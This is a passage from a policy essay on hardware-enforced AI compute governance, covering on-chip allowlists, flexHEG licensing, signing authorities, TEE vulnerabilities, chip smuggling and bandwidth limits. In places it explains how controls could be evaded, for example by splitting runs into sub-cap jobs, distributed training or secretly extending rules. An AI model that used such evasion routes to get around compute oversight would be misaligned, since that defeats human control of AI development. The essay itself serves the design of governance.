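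Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. A logical flaw could still affect every block of the same design, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. The main adversary he considers is a secret, non-state $1 billion project that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state adversary as the more ambitious case.

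A licensed chip can train anything, so this is an operating licence rather than an allowlist. Petrie mentions licences for specific model weights or approved workloads as future work, but doesn't explain how the blocks would identify them. A block that controls addition receives only numbers, which look much the same whether the chip is running a chatbot or training a model. Some other part of the chip would probably have to identify the workload and signal the blocks, and an attacker could target that part instead. The blocks might be more useful as a backup for a flexHEG, to keep a chip from working after someone has cut out the guarantee processor.

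A chip could also slow a suspicious job down instead of stopping it, so a false alarm would only delay a legitimate job. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA A100 and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a single resource to one eighth reduced inference performance by up to 80%. But they did not test training, and a developer with five times as many chips could make up for an 80% slowdown.

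### How existing protections have held up

TEEs are the widely used protection most similar to on-chip allowlisting, and researchers broke them repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. It requires physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment (The Hacker News, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU TEE and run AI workloads without its protection.

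In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responded that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings, but it does not help an authority whose likely adversary owns the building. AMD does sometimes go beyond that scope. In December 2025, it released fixes for another flaw that required physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

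Physical attacks have since become cheaper. The equipment for DDRop, an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026, costs less than $200, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. The attack works against both Intel and AMD chips.

Other attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, from January 2026, lets someone who controls an AMD server run malicious code inside a protected virtual machine. Mior, from November, lets an attacker fake the signed report of which software a machine is running. AMD had prepared new firmware in August, but planned to give server makers the full update for Mior only in December, after the attack was public.

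Attestation can fail even when the TEE itself is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol for connecting to TEEs. A user could verify a genuine server but end up sending data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

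A sealed enclosure around the whole server would make the cheap physical attacks much harder, but it wouldn't stop software-only attacks. A guarantee processor should have fewer of the flaws those attacks exploit than a server CPU, because it can be much smaller and simpler. It will still have some, so safety will depend on how quickly the authority can get a fix onto every chip.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter and Apple's servers

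NVIDIA has already sold chips that restricted what their owners could do with them. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Miners had been buying up the cards that gamers wanted. In March, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. In May, it extended the limiter to new versions of several other cards.

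By August 2021, mining software had recovered about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards, about 15 months after the limiter first appeared. Ethereum ended mining that September.

Owners with a financial motive had beaten the limiter with software, without opening the cards. This is a bad sign for any rule that depends on a chip detecting forbidden work, including an automatic classifier that detects training. It is weaker evidence against an allowlist of exact code, which only has to match code the authority has approved. NVIDIA was also protecting the supply of gaming cards and had no reason to build something that could withstand an attack by a state.

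Some AI companies want restrictions on the hardware that runs their models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to keep a model's weights encrypted on someone else's servers. A key service releases the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment that attests that it is running approved code. This restricts what anyone can do with that model, but the server's operator can still use the chips to run other models and code.

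Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed. Apple records the software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. A user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running software in the log.

This is very close to the narrowest kind of allowlist, and it works in a commercial inference service. Apple shows that a company can run AI on servers that refuse unsigned code, and that outsiders can inspect the software without seeing users' data. The system protects users from intruders and rogue employees, and the public log makes it hard for Apple to deceive them undetected. But it doesn't have to withstand an owner who wants to run something else, because Apple designs the chips, owns the servers, writes the software and holds the signing key. If Apple wanted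 to train a model on these servers, it could sign the training code and the chips would run it.

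## Deploying the system and controlling who approves

Unlike Apple's servers, the chips under a treaty allowlist would belong to many companies and governments, some of them rivals. These owners would have to agree on who holds the signing keys.

### The timetable

Changing the AI chip itself is the slowest option and would take 3.7–7.9 years. Petrie and Aarne note that it would take even longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

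Retrofitted parts or new firmware might take 2–4 years, so a project started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed flexHEG in its tier for mechanisms without working prototypes.

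Whether 2030 is too late depends on the forecast. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If that is right, even a retrofit would arrive too late unless governments first slowed development by other means. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2050 for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job. That would leave time for several generations of chips.

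Governments can require a new component in AI chips fairly easily while TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the advanced ones. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the component.

Petrie and colleagues hoped that commercial demand for model security and US export controls would get the early versions funded. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required strong security in many foreign data centers from 2026. But the US withdrew the framework in May 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

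### Chips the rule would miss

Even if every new AI chip enforced the rule, older chips could still run anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by random inspections and, where possible, retrofits. A few large companies own most of these chips, so the census could find the great majority. However, a government could make companies under its control falsify their records.

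Gomes argues that incomplete coverage is tolerable and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded gasoline. The comparison doesn't work well for a cap on training, because one hidden cluster can complete an entire forbidden run, while a few old cars add only a little lead to the air. If the world had 10 million chips as fast as an H100 and 1% of them weren't covered, those 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

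Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take a year and a half to reach the cap. On-chip enforcement would help because a smuggled chip would still block forbidden jobs and would stop working when its licence expired.

A state might instead tamper with chips at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors test 1 in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that at least one of them ends up in the sample is:

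1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

If 16,000 devices were compromised, enough to reach the cap in six months, the chance of finding at least one by sampling would be over 99.99%. It would still be about 99.97% if the tests detected only half of the compromised devices they examined. But sampling would probably miss a single device compromised to steal a model. It also can't catch a backdoor in the approved design, since every device would match that design.

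The same report would exempt consumer graphics cards. These cards are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips for AI, but anyone buying tens of thousands of them would attract attention. Small groups could use them to run or fine-tune models, which the example rule allows anyway.

Training spread across several sites is a bigger problem, because a developer using chips without interlocks can avoid any site large enough to look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. Four data centers of that size could together reach 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Spreading out the training doesn't help a developer whose chips all have interlocks, because the FLOP count travels with the data.

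### Who signs

The manufacturer now decides which firmware a chip will load. Letting NVIDIA sign the allowlist too would be quickest, but it would give the company power over its customers' work. NVIDIA is also subject to US law, so China would probably treat its signature as the US government's.

A single government could sign the approved workloads for chips it exports. Other countries wouldn't have to trust the mechanism for it to work, although they might refuse to buy the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disablement as politically speculative because chip-importing states will resist giving anyone that much leverage over them.

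For a treaty, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of approvers can extend it if the group can't agree on a replacement. Without that option, one approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

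The option to extend creates a loophole. If three approvers agree to lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP, two of them could secretly extend the old version as well and keep using it in their own data centers. One remedy is to keep each approver's key in a secure device that cannot sign conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

Unanimity also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can become. A k-of-n vote avoids this, but a large enough coalition could write a rule that slows down a rival's chips, so major states would probably insist on a veto.

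Operating licences could work the other way round and require a signature from only one major state, whichever it was. Then nobody could disable a country's chips unless all the signers refused to license them. But each signer could also keep its own chips running whatever the others thought, so such licences couldn't enforce the treaty against the signers.

The most dangerous case is a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips. It could then veto any loosening of the cap, keeping every other country bound by it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to key states. It concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. A state that caught its rival cheating could immediately start its own training run, whereas under enforced rules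 it would first have to get around the restrictions on its own chips.

This is a strong argument against a treaty allowlist, and it comes from two of flexHEG's designers. The main exception they see is that enforcement would be safer if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, which they don't currently consider very plausible.

### Approvals that nobody can withdraw

A country that relied on these chips for its hospitals or banks would want protection against a signer who stopped cooperating. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. It is a simple and fairly strict set of rules that a chip falls back on when its licence or current rules expire.

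The baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. A cluster of 128 H100s, for example, would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The baseline could also include "irrevocably allowed workloads" that authorities have signed as safe, such as inference on a particular model with particular safeguards. A hospital's approved chatbot would then keep working even if every signer withdrew. Most inference chips might never need a licence, and developers would apply for one only for research or training.

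The drawback is that flaws in the baseline may be permanent. An owner who prefers the old baseline can refuse an update, and letting the licence expire, which is the usual threat, only returns the chip to that baseline. For example, if the authority approved inference code without restricting which weights it can run, owners could use it indefinitely to train models with only forward passes. Someone may also find a dangerous new way to misuse an approved model years later. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe baseline rulesets as technically very challenging.

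It also matters who can grant permanent approvals. If each state could do so alone, it could exempt its own workloads from the treaty.

### Objections

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip.

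FlexHEG's designers would reply that their mechanism is public and that owners could inspect it. Requiring several signatures would also prevent a thief from taking over the system with one stolen key. But these points don't fully answer Reber's concern, because a bug in the mechanism could still expose every chip that contains it.

For states that suspect a hidden backdoor, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests passing everything through two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor could then no longer secretly approve a forbidden job. The design does less to protect against sabotage, because a backdoor could still stop the chip by producing a mismatch. Using two processors might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure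 around the processors, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Governments could also abuse the system to suppress research or speech they dislike. The proposed safeguards are to restrict only specialized AI chips, never personal devices, and to require several states to agree on each rule. Requiring agreement protects states from one another, but it gives citizens much less protection if the signing governments all want to censor the same thing. Petrie and colleagues would like the firmware to forbid abusive rules in advance, but they think this is probably infeasible in early versions.

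An allowlist of exact models would be a heavy practical burden on researchers and users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Hugging Face website hosted more than 2 million public models by 2025, and an authority reviewing 1,000 a day would need over five years to get through them. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of them offer GPUs. For many other countries, adapting someone else's open model is the most realistic way to develop their own AI. The example rule would be a much lighter burden because it doesn't restrict inference or smaller training runs.

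Gomes supports hardware governance but proposes starting with milder measures. Chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and check in periodically. Nothing would block training. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking, so that richer countries didn't control all of it.

Finally, a chip can't detect what people do with its outputs. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software does the same computation whether the user wants to fix the flaw or steal from the bank. The authority can allow only models with safeguards, or block certain types of biological data, but other institutions would have to deal with most misuse. This matters less for a cap on training, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But a developer could get around the cap by training ten models separately, each below 10^26 FLOP, and combining them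 outside the system, where no chip would count the total. Petrie and colleagues expect the combination to perform worse than one large model and suggest setting the cap lower to compensate.

### Simpler alternatives

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, if governments let them in. They could see that a data center has 16,000 H100s but not what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the computation by rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, though building one would be difficult.

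Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But they can't see work in private data centers, and a customer can split a run between providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

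Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which they rate as highly feasible within 1–2 years. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. If the slow connection were limited to 1 MB a second, it could still carry 250,000 tokens of chatbot text every second, at four bytes per token. But sharing one full update of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 39 hours, and ordinary training shares an update every few seconds.

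*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such limits as speculative if they are part of the chip but near-term if they are part of the surrounding infrastructure, so inspectors could begin with cables and switches.

Distributed training is making this option less effective. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several sites, shared updates only once every 38 minutes. At 1 MB a second, a group could send 2.3 GB in that time, so developers would still have to compress the 140 GB update about 60-fold. That is hard today, but the authority might have to tighten the limit as methods improved, and a tighter limit would eventually slow down inference. The limit would also do little to stop groups of chips from generating text for reinforcement learning.

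Inference-only chips would avoid the need for a signing authority, because the restriction would be part of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart include them among the technologies that need an early start. But these chips would take years to replace existing ones, and nobody could relax the restriction later. They might still be able to train models with evolution strategies.

For the example rule, inspections combined with bandwidth limits seem better than an on-chip counter this decade. They could be ready sooner, and they don't give anyone the power to shut down another country's chips. The counter would become more valuable if distributed training made bandwidth limits useless.

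### Law and policy in December 2026

Neither US nor EU law requires AI chips to check workloads. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it relies on the figures developers report.

As drafted, the US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

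In mid-November, the act was one of three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them. These are probably the same three bills that Congress was considering in November. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. The main chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would track where the chips go. Neither would limit what a chip can run.

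Location checks are much easier to build than an allowlist, and they could still be a step toward one because both require a chip to have a secure identity key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of servers that check chips' locations by timing their responses would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

AI companies' staff and leaders have asked for ways to slow development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training runs. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger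 model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

A government could use inspectors and court orders to enforce a law like Amodei's on domestic companies. On-chip enforcement would matter more in an international agreement, where no court could reliably stop a state from training a forbidden model.
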